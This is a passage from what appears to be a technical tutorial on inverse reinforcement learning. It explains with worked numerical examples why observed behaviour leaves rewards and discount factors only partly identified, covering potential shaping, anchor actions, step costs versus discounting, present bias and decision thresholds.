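The right-hand side is an average, so it can't exceed $e^{\gamma g_{\max}}$, where $g_{\max}$ is the largest gap. In the state with the largest gap, this means $g_{\max} \le \gamma g_{\max}$. Since $\gamma$ is less than 1, $g_{\max}$ can't be positive. The same argument shows that the smallest gap can't be negative, so the gap is zero everywhere.

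The theorem therefore accounts for the 23 numbers missing from the earlier count on the walker's grid. They are the values of the squares, one for each square.

Cao and colleagues also checked this numerically. They generated random rewards and transitions for 10 states and 5 actions, computed the exact policy, and fitted a reward function to it from six random starting points. The fitted rewards reproduced the policy almost perfectly but did not match the true ones. Sampling error can't explain the mismatch, because the fit used the exact policy and transition probabilities.

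### Two states, two reward functions

A small example shows the effect of the free numbers. An agent is always in one of two states, X or Y, and can stay or move to the other. Let $\gamma = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 1$, and suppose the observer finds that the agent picks each action half the time in both states.

Setting $v = 0$ everywhere makes every reward $\log 0.5 = -0.693$. We call these the flat rewards. Setting $v(X) = 4$ and $v(Y) = 0$ gives the tilted rewards. The formula gives a reward of $-0.693 + 4 - 0.5 \times 4 = 1.307$ for staying in X, for example. Each action's value is its reward plus half the value of the next state.

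| | Stay in X | Move from X | Stay in Y | Move from Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat rewards | −0.693 | −0.693 | −0.693 | −0.693 |
| Action values with flat rewards | −0.693 | −0.693 | −0.693 | −0.693 |
| Tilted rewards | 1.307 | 3.307 | −0.693 | −2.693 |
| Action values with tilted rewards | 3.307 | 3.307 | −0.693 | −0.693 |

Under either reward function, the two actions in each state have equal action values, so the agent picks between them at random. The state values also come out as intended. In X, for example, the tilted rewards give a value of $\log(2e^{3.307}) = 4$.

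The two explanations of this random behaviour are very different. With flat rewards, the agent doesn't care where it is or what it does. With tilted rewards, it would much rather be in X, but the reward for leaving X is 2 higher than the reward for staying, which exactly makes up for what it loses by leaving.

If the exit from X is blocked, so that both actions leave the agent there, and the rewards stay the same, the two agents behave differently. The agent with flat rewards still picks at random. The agent with tilted rewards no longer gives up anything by choosing to move, so the extra reward of 2 makes it pick move with probability $1/(1+e^{-2}) = 0.88$. Although Y is unchanged, this agent also moves from Y to X 71% of the time instead of half, because X is now worth 6.87 to it.

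The observer could also have chosen another number for $v(X)$. If $v(X) = x$ and $v(Y) = 0$, the log-odds of picking move in the blocked state are $x/2$. With $x = -4$, the agent would pick move only 12% of the time. Every value of $x$ fits the original behaviour, so that behaviour does not constrain the prediction for the blocked state at all.

With flat rewards, the agent doesn't need to plan, because it can choose actions by comparing their immediate rewards. Cao and colleagues argue that many maximum-entropy IRL methods tacitly assume such a short-sighted agent. That seems too strong as a general claim because, as they note in an appendix, the formula those methods use differs from that of a planning agent only when actions have random outcomes.

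### How the ambiguity depends on the behavioural model

Ng and colleagues prove that potential shaping does not change which behaviour is optimal, whatever the transitions, but their shaping terms are attached to transitions. Here the tilted rewards are attached to actions, so blocking an exit can make an agent with those rewards behave differently from one with flat rewards, even though the two reward functions differ by shaping. If the tilted rewards had been attached to transitions, an agent that tried to leave the blocked state and failed would get 1.307, the reward for going from X to X, instead of 3.307. It would then pick at random, like the agent with flat rewards.

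Skalse and Abate deal with this by letting the reward depend on the state, the action and the next state. They identify a second way to change the reward without changing behaviour, which they call S′-redistribution. Suppose a step on ice takes the walker to one of two squares with equal probability. The walker may get 4 in one square and nothing in the other, or 2 in both. The expected reward is the same and the walker can't control where it ends up, so we can't tell from its choices which is true. A transition that never occurs can have any reward. In the earlier example, moving never led from X back to X until the exit was blocked, so the behaviour before then was consistent with any reward for that transition.

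Skalse and Abate prove that, under both softmax models (Boltzmann rationality and entropy regularisation), two reward functions give the same policy exactly when they differ by some combination of potential shaping and S′-redistribution. Attaching rewards to actions instead of transitions doesn't remove the ambiguity. They point out that redistribution alone then has no effect and shaping alone allows only constant potentials, but combining the two still allows any potential. The flat and tilted rewards differ by such a combination.

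Exact optimality leaves more open. An observer can again choose any value function, say $\psi$. The rewards then have to satisfy

$$r(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\,\psi(s') \le \psi(s),$$

with equality for the optimal actions and only for those. The inferior actions may fall short by any amount. On the walker's grid, if each square has one best move, this adds 69 unknown shortfalls to the 23 unknown values. All 92 rewards can then vary, though only within the limits that the inequalities set.

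The difference matters to someone comparing imperfect plans. In the environment where the observer watched the agent, they can work out from either softmax policy how the agent's reward function ranks all policies, including bad ones that the agent would rarely follow. An optimal policy reveals only which policies are best, except in cases such as a single state with two actions. The observer of an optimal walker would know that it should go to A, but perhaps not whether going to B is better than wandering about. Even identifying all the best policies requires seeing every optimal action. Skalse and Abate show that if two moves are equally good and the walker always takes the same one, the observer can't determine the full set of optimal policies.

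As Section 1 mentioned, Skalse and Abate show that none of the three models guarantees a safe transfer to a new environment. They measure how differently two reward functions rank policies on a scale from 0 to 1. For any policy, and however slightly the transition probabilities change, some two reward functions that fit the policy are a distance of 1 apart in the new environment. They prove the same for a change of discount factor. These worst-case results show that behaviour can't rule out a reward function that would fail badly after a small change, but they don't show that an observer is likely to choose one.

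### Rewards that depend only on the state

An observer can reduce the ambiguity by considering fewer reward functions. A common restriction is that the reward depends only on the state and not on the action. Every action in a state then earns the same immediate reward, so any preference between two actions must come from where they lead:

$$\alpha\log\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi(a'|s)} = \gamma\sum_{s'}\big(P(s'|s,a) - P(s'|s,a')\big)\,v(s').$$

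In the example with X and Y, the left-hand side is zero, so $v(X) = v(Y)$ and both states have the same reward. The restriction therefore excludes the tilted rewards and leaves the flat ones, up to a constant.

Cao and colleagues prove that a state-only reward function fits the policy if and only if these equations have a solution, so the agent's behaviour can rule out every such function. In the example, a solution requires the log-odds of moving out of X to be the negative of the log-odds of moving out of Y. If the agent leaves X 90% of the time, a state-only reward function fits only if the agent leaves Y 10% of the time.

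Passing this test doesn't show that the restriction is true. An agent with the tilted rewards passes it, because it picks at random in both states. An observer who relied on the restriction would conclude that this agent was indifferent and predict that it would pick move half the time if the exit were blocked. It would actually pick move 88% of the time.

Even when the restriction is true, it may not be enough to identify the rewards. If each action in a given state always leads to the same next state, the rewards are identifiable up to a constant exactly when all the states are linked. Two states are linked directly if the agent can reach either of them in one step from the same state, and indirectly if a chain of direct links connects them. For example, X and Y are linked because an agent in X can reach either in one step.

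A grid fails this condition if it has no goals and the walker must move to a neighbouring square at every step, with no moves against the edge allowed. If the squares are coloured like a chessboard, every step changes the walker's colour of square, so no black square is linked to a white one. An observer could add $c$ to the reward of every black square and subtract $c/\gamma$ from that of every white one without affecting behaviour, because the discounted loss on the next white square cancels each gain on a black one. Letting the walker stay put on one square would link the two colours.

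When outcomes are random, the agent also needs enough different actions for its behaviour to reveal its reward. Cao and colleagues give the extreme case of an agent with only one action, which may lead to any state. All the states are linked, but the agent makes no choices to observe. They add that Fu and colleagues, in an earlier result, don't clearly state the condition the actions must meet, and that the result is false under some readings.

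Whether the reward can plausibly be restricted to a function of state alone depends on the agent. The restriction suits a walker whose steps all take the same effort. On hilly ground, where steps uphill take more effort, the reward depends on which way the walker goes, so a state-only reward function would misrepresent it.

### Fixing one action's reward

Economists more often assume that they know the reward of one action, usually zero, in every state. Kang calls this the anchor-action assumption and attributes the classical identification result to Magnac and Thesmar (2002). Cao and colleagues' formula shows why it works. If action $a_0$ has zero reward, setting $r_v(s,a_0) = 0$ gives

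$$v(s) = -\alpha\log\pi(a_0|s) + \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a_0)\,v(s').$$

The policy leaves one unknown per state, and the assumption supplies one linear equation for each. Because $\gamma$ is less than 1, these equations have exactly one solution, and the formula for $r_v$ then gives the rewards of all the other actions.

If the anchor action is to quit, with nothing gained or lost afterwards, the last term disappears and $v(s) = -\alpha\log\pi(\text{quit}|s)$. With $\alpha = 1$, a state where the agent quits 10% of the time is worth 2.3 to it, and one where it quits 1% of the time is worth 4.6.

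The choice of anchor can change conclusions about whether the agent dislikes an action. Suppose the agent leaves X 90% of the time and Y half the time. If the observer sets the reward for staying to zero in both states, moving has a reward of 3.81 in X and −1.61 in Y. If the observer instead sets the reward for moving to zero, staying has a reward of −2.00 in X and −0.20 in Y. Both sets of rewards fit the behaviour perfectly, but moving from Y is less rewarding in itself than staying there under the first set and slightly more rewarding under the second.

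In a task that never ends, the anchor action's reward doesn't have to be zero. If it is 5 in every state, all the inferred rewards will be 5 too low, which doesn't affect the policy. But the inferred rewards can be misleading if the anchor's reward differs between states. With the tilted rewards, staying earns 1.307 in X and −0.693 in Y, and an observer who set both to zero would again conclude that the agent was indifferent.

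Skalse and Abate point out that restricting the set of possible reward functions never increases the ambiguity, but helps only if the set still contains the true one. For instance, an observer who assumed that the agent gets a reward for just one transition would eliminate all ambiguity from potential shaping, because no two such reward functions differ by potential shaping. That assumption might be sensible for an agent built to reach a single target. Skalse and Abate also consider observers who think that the true reward function is probably simple or probably sparse (zero for most transitions). These observers' conclusions can then hold with the same probability as the assumption, but that probability comes from their prior beliefs and not from the agent's behaviour.

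An observer who knows $\alpha$ and only wants to know how much better one policy is than another in the original environment can use any reward function that fits the behaviour, without further restrictions. Potential shaping changes the total reward of every policy from a given starting state by the same amount, so it doesn't change the differences between policies.

To check whether two inferred reward functions differ only in this harmless way, an observer can convert both to a standard form. In one method that Skalse and Abate propose, the observer chooses any policy and computes the value of each state under it, without the entropy bonus. The observer then subtracts the current state's value from each reward and adds the discounted value of the next state. With the random policy, both the flat and the tilted rewards become zero for every action. This shows that neither reward function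 favours any policy over another as long as the exit from X is open, but not that the agent's real rewards are zero.

### When the task has a deadline

Deadlines give an observer another way to separate immediate from future rewards. At the last step, the agent's choice depends only on immediate rewards and any final reward for the state it ends in. Cao and colleagues assume that the observer knows this final reward and that the other rewards don't change as the deadline approaches. They build on work by Kim and colleagues (2021), who studied tasks in which each action has only one possible outcome and the final reward is zero.

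For X and Y, two steps are enough to determine all four rewards up to a constant if the final reward is zero. At the last step, an agent with tilted rewards picks "move" in X with probability 0.88, while one with flat rewards picks at random, so the two reward functions no longer produce the same behaviour. The agent's choices at this step show the difference between the two rewards within each state. One step earlier, an agent in X has to compare ending up in X with ending up in Y, so its choices show how the rewards in one state compare with those in the other.

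The observer has to see many short runs, because each run shows only one choice at each distance from the deadline. The inference also depends heavily on the assumption that rewards stay the same throughout a run. If an agent found moving more tiring towards the end, the observer would mistake part of that change for a difference in the value of the states.

### Continuous states and real data

When states include quantities that vary continuously, such as position or temperature, there are infinitely many states, and the policy leaves a whole function undetermined instead of a list of numbers. In the 2026 lecture note, Kang allows continuous states with a finite number of actions and proves that the recursion for soft values still has exactly one solution when rewards are bounded, so each reward function still gives one policy.

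Restricting the form of the reward can reduce the undetermined value function to a few unknown numbers. Cao and colleagues study an agent that controls a single quantity, its state. The next state is a linear function of the current state and the action, plus random noise. If the reward is quadratic in the state and the action, the value function is quadratic in the state, and only its three coefficients remain undetermined. Changing one of them, the constant term, only adds a constant to the reward.

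A reward that depends on the state alone can't explain every behaviour, so an observer can test that assumption. Suppose the agent controls the temperature of a room, and each period's temperature equals the last one plus the heating plus noise of constant size. A state-only quadratic reward function fits only if the agent aims for the same temperature from every starting point. If the target is 20 degrees and the room is at 16, the agent must aim to close the whole gap in one period. No such function fits an agent that closes only half the gap, perhaps because its reward also depends on how much it heats. If a state-only reward function does fit, it is the only one that does, up to a constant.

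So far the observer has known the policy and the transition probabilities exactly. With real data they have to estimate both, which is hard even with a valid anchor. The equation for $v$ contains an average over next states, but in a continuous space the agent may never visit exactly the same state twice, so the data contain only one next state for each state visited. Kang shows that using this single observation in place of the average causes no problem unless the estimation method squares the error.

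Suppose an action leads with equal probability to a state worth 0 or a state worth 4, and $\gamma = 0.5$. The correct discounted average is 1, but each observed transition gives either 0 or 2, so even the correct value function has an average squared error of 1. Minimising this error favours functions that assign the possible next states values that are too similar, and more data doesn't remove this bias. The bias disappears if every action has only one possible outcome.

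Kang's lecture note presents a method by Kang, Yoganarasimhan and colleagues (2025) that corrects for the extra error and fits the model by gradient steps. Such a correction removes a bias in estimation, but an observer who anchors the wrong action will still get the wrong rewards.

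## Step costs, discounting and impatience

An agent may pass up a better goal for a nearer one because each step carries a penalty, called a step cost, or because it discounts delayed rewards. An observer who knows neither the step cost nor the discount factor has to work out which explanation is right, since the two can predict different behaviour when conditions change. For example, a moving walkway that saved effort but no time might lead a walker that dislikes steps to choose the farther goal, but it would not affect one that dislikes waiting.

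### When the two explanations agree

Consider a walker that pays nothing for steps but multiplies a reward by $\gamma$ for each step of delay. To keep the formulas short, assume that a goal's reward arrives just after the last move, so that a goal $d$ moves away is worth $\gamma^d R$. The discounting walker picks A when $\gamma^{d_A}R_A > \gamma^{d_B}R_B$. If both rewards are positive, taking logarithms gives

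$$\log R_A - d_A(-\log\gamma) \;>\; \log R_B - d_B(-\log\gamma).$$

A step-cost walker would follow the same rule if its goals were worth $\log R_A$ and $\log R_B$ and its step cost were $-\log\gamma$. So an observer who sees only error-free choices between single, certain goals can't distinguish the step-cost walker from the discounting one, no matter how many goals there are.

For example, if A is worth twice as much as B and $\gamma = 0.82$, the discounting walker's critical detour is $\log 2/(-\log 0.82) = 3.49$ steps. The step-cost walker with goals worth 10 and 3 and a step cost of 2 has a critical detour of 3.5 steps, so both walkers choose A at a detour of 3 and B at a detour of 4.

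Many discount factors fit these choices equally well. A walker with $\gamma = 0.9$ for whom A is worth 1.45 times as much as B behaves the same way as a walker with $\gamma = 0.5$ for whom A is worth 11.3 times as much. Even an observer who knew that A was worth exactly twice as much as B, and that steps cost nothing, could only narrow $\gamma$ to between 0.79 and 0.84.

### Giving up on distant goals

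The two walkers behave differently if they can stay put, at a value of 0. The step-cost walker sets out for A from four steps away but not from six, because six steps cost 12 and A is worth only 10. A discounting walker with goals worth 10 and 5 sets out from any distance. Even at 30 steps, A is worth 0.026 to it, which is more than the 0 it gets by staying put. Taking logarithms no longer makes the two walkers equivalent, because staying put would then be worth $\log 0$, which is minus infinity, and no step-cost walker has an option that bad.

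This test works only if staying put is worth nothing to the discounting walker. If resting brings an immediate reward of 1, that walker sets out for A from 11 steps away but not from 12, and for B from 8 but not from 9. All its options now have positive values, so a step-cost walker can again match its choices. An observer who sees a walker give up can conclude only that it has a step cost or that it has something better to do. The observer learns more from a walker that persists. If it sets out for A from 30 steps away when staying put is worth nothing, its step cost can't be above a thirtieth of A's value.

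Step-cost and discounting walkers also behave differently when the goals are unpleasant. A step-cost walker that has to keep moving until it reaches one of two bad goals may hurry, because every extra step adds to its total cost. A discounting walker delays its arrival for as long as it can, since a later loss counts for less.

### Errors at different distances

If the walkers err, an observer can compare them without an opt-out. Suppose each walker chooses between complete routes by softmax. The step-cost walker's log-odds depend only on the detour, so making both routes five steps longer changes nothing. For the discounting walker, the log-odds are

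$$\log\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = \beta\big(\gamma^{d_A}R_A - \gamma^{d_B}R_B\big),$$

and five extra steps multiply them by $0.82^5 = 0.37$. With goals worth 10 and 5, $\beta = 1$, and A and B three steps and one step away, this walker picks A 80% of the time. At eight and six steps, it picks A only 63% of the time. The step-cost walker with $\beta = 0.5$ picks A 82% of the time in both cases.

An observer can also keep B one step away and move A farther off. At detours of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, the discounting walker's log-odds are 4.10, 2.62, 1.41, 0.42 and −0.39. Each drop is 0.82 times the one before, so the observer can work out $\gamma$ without knowing $\beta$ or the rewards. The step-cost walker's log-odds fall by the same amount every time. Lapses of attention also shrink the drops at long detours, but they shrink them at short detours too, where the discounting walker's drops are largest.

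These tests rely on softmax, which makes errors depend on the difference between two values. If errors depended on the ratio instead, with choice probabilities proportional to the values of the goals, a discounting walker's log-odds would be $\log(R_A/R_B)$ plus $\log\gamma$ for each step of detour. The log-odds would then follow a straight line, and the observer would again be unable to tell discounting from a step cost.

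Transport researchers usually attribute the preference for short routes to costs. In the recursive models that Tran and colleagues review, a traveller picks one road link after another, each with its own utility, until reaching the destination. Without discounting, such a model can break down on a network with loops, because the number of possible routes is infinite. An entropy-regularised walker on a grid has at most $4^n$ routes of $n$ moves, and a step cost of $c$ multiplies a route's weight by $e^{-c/\alpha}$ at each move. The total weight of all routes is therefore finite if $c$ is above $\alpha\log 4$, or about $1.39\alpha$. If $c$ is much lower, the walker's values may be infinite. An analyst who adds a discount factor to avoid this is assuming something about the traveller's patience to make the mathematics work.

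### Uncertain delays and several goals

An observer can tell the two walkers apart by how they respond to risk, even if they never err. Suppose two paths lead to the same goal. One always takes 4 steps, and the other takes either 1 or 9 with equal probability. The step-cost walker compares the average number of steps, 4 against 5, and takes the reliable path. The discounting walker compares average discounts. With $\gamma = 0.82$, the reliable path keeps 45% of the goal's value and the unreliable one keeps $(0.82 + 0.17)/2$, or 49%, so this walker takes the unreliable path. The observer doesn't need to know the goal's value, because both paths lead to the same goal.

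The test assumes that the walker maximises its expected total. A step-cost walker that instead maximised the expected value of $e^{\text{total}}$, which is a form of risk-seeking, would match the discounting walker here too, since $e^{\log R - d(-\log\gamma)} = \gamma^d R$.

When a walk has several goals, step costs and discounting can lead to different choices even without risk. Suppose the walk ends only once the walker has collected both goals, with A four steps away in one direction and B three steps away in the other. Collecting B first takes 10 steps, and collecting A first takes 11. The step-cost walker starts with B because that order is shorter. If A is worth 10 and B is worth 5, the discounting walker starts with A because it values that order at 5.08 and the shorter one at 4.13.

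### A chance that the task ends

A patient agent can behave like an impatient one if the task may end early. If the walk ends with probability $q$ at each step, the walker reaches a goal $d$ steps away with probability $(1-q)^d$, so the goal's expected value is $(1-q)^d R$. A walker that doesn't discount but faces an 18% risk per step therefore makes the same choices as one that faces no risk and discounts with $\gamma = 0.82$. This also holds with step costs, because a later step's cost applies only if the walk lasts that long.

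When a walker both discounts and faces this risk, its choices depend only on the product $\gamma(1-q)$. If the observer knows the risk is 10% per step and infers a product of 0.82, the walker's own discount factor is $0.82/0.9 = 0.91$. Removing the risk would then raise the critical detour from 3.5 to 7.4 steps when A is worth twice as much as B. If the walker didn't discount at all and the whole effect came from an 18% risk, removing the risk would make it go to A from any distance. The calculation uses the risk the walker believes it faces, which may differ from the real one.

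### Step costs and discounting together

An agent can both pay for steps and discount. A goal $d$ moves away is then worth

$$\gamma^d R - c\,(1 + \gamma + \dots + \gamma^{d-1}) = \gamma^d\Big(R + \frac{c}{1-\gamma}\Big) - \frac{c}{1-\gamma}.$$

The last term is the same for every goal, so choices between goals depend only on $\gamma$ and on $R + c/(1-\gamma)$. The $c/(1-\gamma)$ added to each reward is the discounted cost of walking forever, which the walker avoids by reaching any goal.

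With $\gamma = 0.9$, a step cost of 1 and goals A and B worth 10 and 5, the walker chooses as if there were no step cost and the goals were worth 20 and 15. The critical detour is 2.7 steps, but would be 6.6 without the step cost. An observer who knew $\gamma$ but overlooked the step cost would conclude that A was worth only a third more than B, when it is worth twice as much.

Softmax choices and an opt-out together let the observer separate all these quantities. With each step that one goal moves away, the drop in the log-odds still shrinks by a factor of $\gamma$, so the observer can find $\gamma$ as before. As a goal gets farther away, the log-odds of setting out instead of staying put approach $-\beta c/(1-\gamma)$. Since $\gamma$ is known, this limit gives $\beta c$. The observer can then work out $\beta R_A$ and $\beta R_B$, and only the scale $\beta$ remains unknown.

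The formula also shows when adding a constant to all rewards changes behaviour. A bonus of $k$ on every move turns the step cost $c$ into $c - k$ and adds

$$k\,\frac{1-\gamma^d}{1-\gamma}$$

to the value of a walk of $d$ moves. This depends on $d$, so the bonus favours longer walks. In the last example, a bonus of 1 cancels the step cost and raises the critical detour from 2.7 to 6.6 steps. A bonus of 3 makes each move worth 2, so that walking forever is worth 20, and the walker never goes to either goal.

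As noted in Section 2, such a bonus does not affect choices in an endless task. It also does not affect them if every run has the same length, or if the agent keeps collecting the bonus after reaching a goal. A researcher who rescales an agent's rewards so that the lowest is zero therefore has to check how the task ends. On the walker's grid, this rescaling would remove the penalty for walking.

### Why choices leave the discount factor open

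An observer can infer the walker's discount factor $\gamma$ from its errors because its reward function has only a few unknowns. If every state and action can have its own reward, an observer can find rewards that fit the agent's policy for any $\gamma$.

Take the agent from the last section that is always in state X or Y and can stay or move, and suppose that it leaves X 90% of the time and Y half the time. Let $\alpha = 1$ and let staying have zero reward. The observer can then choose any $\gamma$ below 1 and solve for the reward for moving:

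| Assumed γ | Reward for moving from X | Reward for moving from Y |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.20 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 3.81 | −1.61 |
| 0.9 | 16.68 | −14.48 |

All three rows predict the observed behaviour exactly. In the first, the agent ignores the future and likes leaving X. In the last, it cares a great deal about the future and accepts a large penalty for leaving Y, because being in X gives it the chance of a large reward for leaving. Fixing the reward of one action was enough to identify the other rewards when $\gamma$ was known, but it is not enough when $\gamma$ is unknown.

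In *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function*, Hao, Kasahara and Shimotsu (2026) count $2JK$ equations but $2JK + J + 1$ unknowns in a model with $J$ states and $K$ actions. Of the $J + 1$ missing restrictions, $J$ correspond to the one number per state that potential shaping leaves free, and the other is for the discount factor.

Rawat and Rust report that economists often deal with this by treating the discount factor as known, and Hao and colleagues find that most studies fix it between 0.9 and 0.99. Studies that estimate it often arrive at lower values. As the table shows, a wrong value can distort every inferred reward even when the model fits the behaviour perfectly.

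### Variables that change only the future

An observer can learn about $\gamma$ from behaviour by finding a variable that changes an agent's expected future rewards but not its present reward. If the agent's current choice responds to that variable, the agent must care about the future, and the size of the response shows how much. Economists call the assumption that the variable doesn't affect present reward an exclusion restriction. *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring and Daljord, 2018) collects examples from applied work. One study uses the expected quality of future games to explain purchases of game consoles, and another uses expected resale prices to explain purchases of textbooks.

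The idea is simplest when the agent can quit with nothing gained or lost. As in the last section, a square where the walker quits with probability $p$ is then worth $-\log p$ if $\alpha = 1$. Suppose going on has the same step cost from two squares, north and south. From the north square it leads to a square where the walker quits 10% of the time, which is worth 2.30, and from the south square it leads to one where the walker quits half the time, which is worth 0.69. The log-odds of going on rather than quitting should therefore be $1.61\gamma$ higher in the north square. If the observer measures a difference of 1.45, $\gamma$ must be 0.90. The observer doesn't need to know the step cost, because it cancels out.

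Many applied researchers have assumed that one variable of this kind always identifies the discount factor. Abbring and Daljord prove that it does so when one action ends the task, as here, or resets the situation, like replacing an engine. In general, however, a variable can affect prospects differently at different times, and the equation for $\gamma$ takes the form

$$\text{difference in log-odds} = a_1\gamma + a_2\gamma^2 + a_3\gamma^3 + \dots,$$

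where the observer can calculate the coefficients from choice and transition probabilities. Suppose a variable improves prospects one step ahead and worsens them two steps ahead, so that $a_1 = 2$, $a_2 = -2$ and the rest are zero. A difference of 0.32 then fits both $\gamma = 0.2$ and $\gamma = 0.8$. The agent may respond weakly because it barely cares about the future, or because it cares enough to weigh the later loss against the earlier gain.

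Abbring and Daljord show that the number of solutions is finite once values of $\gamma$ close to 1 are excluded. A second variable can often identify the correct one, because the true $\gamma$ has to solve both equations. Exclusion restrictions can also turn out to be false. In the example, the right-hand side can't exceed 0.5, so a difference of 0.6 would mean that no discount factor fits and some assumption is wrong.

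These results still depend on a model of the noise, meaning the private shocks that make choices look random. Abbring and Daljord cite work by Norets and Tang showing that if the observer knows almost nothing about the distribution of these shocks, every discount factor between 0 and 1 fits the data.

An estimate obtained this way may not measure patience in general. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov, 2020) describes an earlier study of margarine purchases. The price of a rival brand doesn't affect how much a shopper enjoys the brand they buy, but it helps predict next week's prices, which matter to someone about to form a habit. The study estimated a discount factor of 0.41 per week. Taken literally, this means a reward four weeks away is worth less than 3% as much as an immediate one. It seems more likely that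 shoppers hardly plan ahead when they buy margarine.

### Using what is known about the rewards

Hao and colleagues use economic theory about the rewards to narrow down $\gamma$. For example, theory implies that doubling all prices doubles a firm's maximum profit, and that profit doesn't fall when market conditions improve. Each candidate $\gamma$ implies certain rewards, and the observer rejects any candidate whose rewards break these rules.

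Equalities, such as the rule about doubling prices, can reduce the candidates to a few points or one, while inequalities usually leave a range. In the example with X and Y, an observer who knew that moving from Y cost the agent no more than 5 could conclude that $\gamma$ was at most 0.76. With the right restrictions, the method can also identify $\gamma$ without fixing the reward of any action, and sometimes when the rewards remain partly unknown.

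Hao and colleagues apply the method to farmers in Story County, Iowa, between 2012 and 2023. One group planted corn after corn about 40% of the time instead of always rotating crops. Assuming only that the payoff rises with market profitability, they place this group's yearly discount factor between 0.681 and 0.848, entirely below the values that most studies assume. However, the method suits farms better than commuters because there is much more theory about profit than about what a person enjoys.

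### Preferences that reverse

All of this assumes exponential discounting, in which each further step of delay multiplies a reward by the same $\gamma$. People often don't discount this way. In an example by Richard Thaler, people who prefer one apple today to two tomorrow tend to prefer two apples in a year and a day to one in a year. No single $\gamma$ can explain both choices, because the extra wait is one day each time.

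Hyperbolic discounting can explain preference reversals. It divides a reward $t$ steps away by $1 + kt$, so an extra step matters less when the reward is already distant. Suppose $k = 1$ and a walker can reach goal A, worth 10, in six steps or goal B, worth 5, in three. The discounted values are $10/7 = 1.43$ for A and $5/4 = 1.25$ for B, so the walker prefers A. After two steps that bring it closer to both goals, the values are $10/5 = 2$ for A and $5/2 = 2.5$ for B, so it prefers B. Neither a step cost nor exponential discounting predicts this change, because A is still three steps farther away than B.

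What such an agent does depends on how it deals with its own changes of mind. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, distinguish three types:

- A resolute agent keeps to the preferences it had at the start, so the walker goes to A.
- A naïve agent follows its current preferences and doesn't expect them to change. The walker sets out for A and may turn off to B on the way.
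- A sophisticated agent foresees the change and plans around it. If another route to A of the same length stays well away from B, the walker takes that one.

All three walkers behave identically under exponential discounting, the only form of discounting for which preferences never reverse. The naïve walker is the easiest to recognise because it may change direction even though nothing on the grid has changed. The resolute walker can look just like an exponential discounter on a single walk.

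Skalse and Abate also ask what an observer can infer about the rewards if the discount function is known. For naïve and sophisticated agents with softmax choice, behaviour determines the rewards up to an adapted form of potential shaping, which leaves one free number per state, much as in the exponential case. This ambiguity becomes a problem when the observer wants to know what the agent would do if it discounted differently, for instance what would be best for a hyperbolic discounter by the standards of an exponential one.

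Skalse and Abate prove that an agent's behaviour under one way of discounting doesn't determine which policy would be optimal under another. This holds in any task of limited length where the agent has some influence over where it goes, unless the two ways of discounting give the next step the same weight relative to the present. For every reward function, there is another that produces the same observed behaviour but a different optimal policy under the new discounting. The theorem also covers other discount functions, including one that ignores everything beyond a fixed number of steps. Like their results on new environments, it describes the worst case.

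A reversal does not prove hyperbolic discounting either. Someone who is hungry today may want the apple now because it is worth more now, with no change in how they discount. *Competitive Credit and Present Bias*, a 2026 paper on lending, shows that discounting that varies randomly over time can also account for such reversals. In the simplest case, an unusually impatient person expects to be more patient later. An observer who asked again on a patient day might see no reversal, or the opposite one.

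Uncertainty about risk can also produce hyperbolic discounting. Suppose the walk may end at a constant rate that the walker doesn't know, and its beliefs about that rate follow an exponential distribution with mean $k$. The average probability of lasting $t$ steps is then $1/(1+kt)$. But this walker learns from each safe step. After two of them it thinks the risk is probably low, and it values A at 4.29 and B at 3.75, so it carries on to A. An observer who watches the whole walk can therefore distinguish it from the naïve walker, although the two would give identical answers to the same questions at the start.

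### Separating present bias from patience

Economists often use quasi-hyperbolic discounting, which is simpler than the hyperbolic model. It gives a reward $t \geq 1$ steps away the weight $b\gamma^t$, where $b$ is a present-bias factor that applies equally to all future rewards. With $b = 1$ this is ordinary exponential discounting. The model fits Thaler's choices whenever $b\gamma < 1/2 < \gamma$.

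Abbring and colleagues show how to infer both $b$ and $\gamma$ for sophisticated agents, using two exclusion restrictions. Choices in the last two periods of a task reveal only the product $b\gamma$, because the agent weights the next period by $b\gamma$. Separating the two numbers takes at least three periods. In the first period, the agent gives the second a weight of $b\gamma$ and the third a weight of $b\gamma^2$, so dividing the third period's weight by the second's gives $\gamma$.

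In practice, the present-bias factor $b$ and the long-run discount factor $\gamma$ are hard to separate. Abbring and colleagues simulated a three-period task with six states, $b = 0.8$ and $\gamma = 0.5$. Their method recovered both values from the exact choice probabilities. But when they applied it to 100 simulated data sets, each with a million agents, only the estimates of the product $b\gamma$ stayed close to the true value of 0.4. The separate estimates of $b$ and $\gamma$ were spread along the curve $b = 0.4/\gamma$. An exponential model fitted to the same kind of data gave a discount factor of 0.40. An analyst who left out present bias would therefore get a precise estimate and mistake it for the agent's long-run discount factor, which is actually 0.5.

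Abbring and colleagues suggest looking for evidence of commitment instead. A sophisticated agent that expects to give in to temptation may want to limit its future options, for example by locking away savings. On the grid, such a walker might give up some reward to have goal B walled off before it sets out. A walker that only has step costs or discounts exponentially would never do this, since it has no reason to guard against its own later choices.

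## Decision thresholds

The walker's critical detour of 3.5 steps, at which it switches from goal A to goal B, is a decision threshold. It follows from the values of the goals and the step cost, so it changes when they do. For example, halving the step cost from 2 to 1 doubles the critical detour to 7. Another walker might refuse any detour longer than 3.5 steps, whatever the step cost.

A decision threshold is derived if it can be calculated from the agent's values, costs and beliefs, and independent if it can't. Only an independent threshold adds a parameter to infer. Examples are a minimum salary that a job seeker never revises, a size of loss at which a planner stops thinking ahead, and a fixed amount of evidence that an agent requires before it decides. An observer who mistakes an independent threshold for a derived one will infer costs or values that the agent doesn't have.

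### Searching for a good offer

Suppose an agent sees offers one at a time, each equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Each look costs 0.02, and the agent can look as often as it likes. If the current offer is $z$, the next one beats it with probability $1-z$, and by $(1-z)/2$ on average when it does. The expected gain from one more look is therefore $(1-z)^2/2$. The agent should accept when this is less than the cost of looking, so the threshold solves

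$$\frac{(1-z)^2}{2} = 0.02, \qquad z = 0.8.$$

An agent with a fixed standard of 0.8 accepts and rejects exactly the same offers, so we can't tell the two agents apart by watching more searches of this kind.

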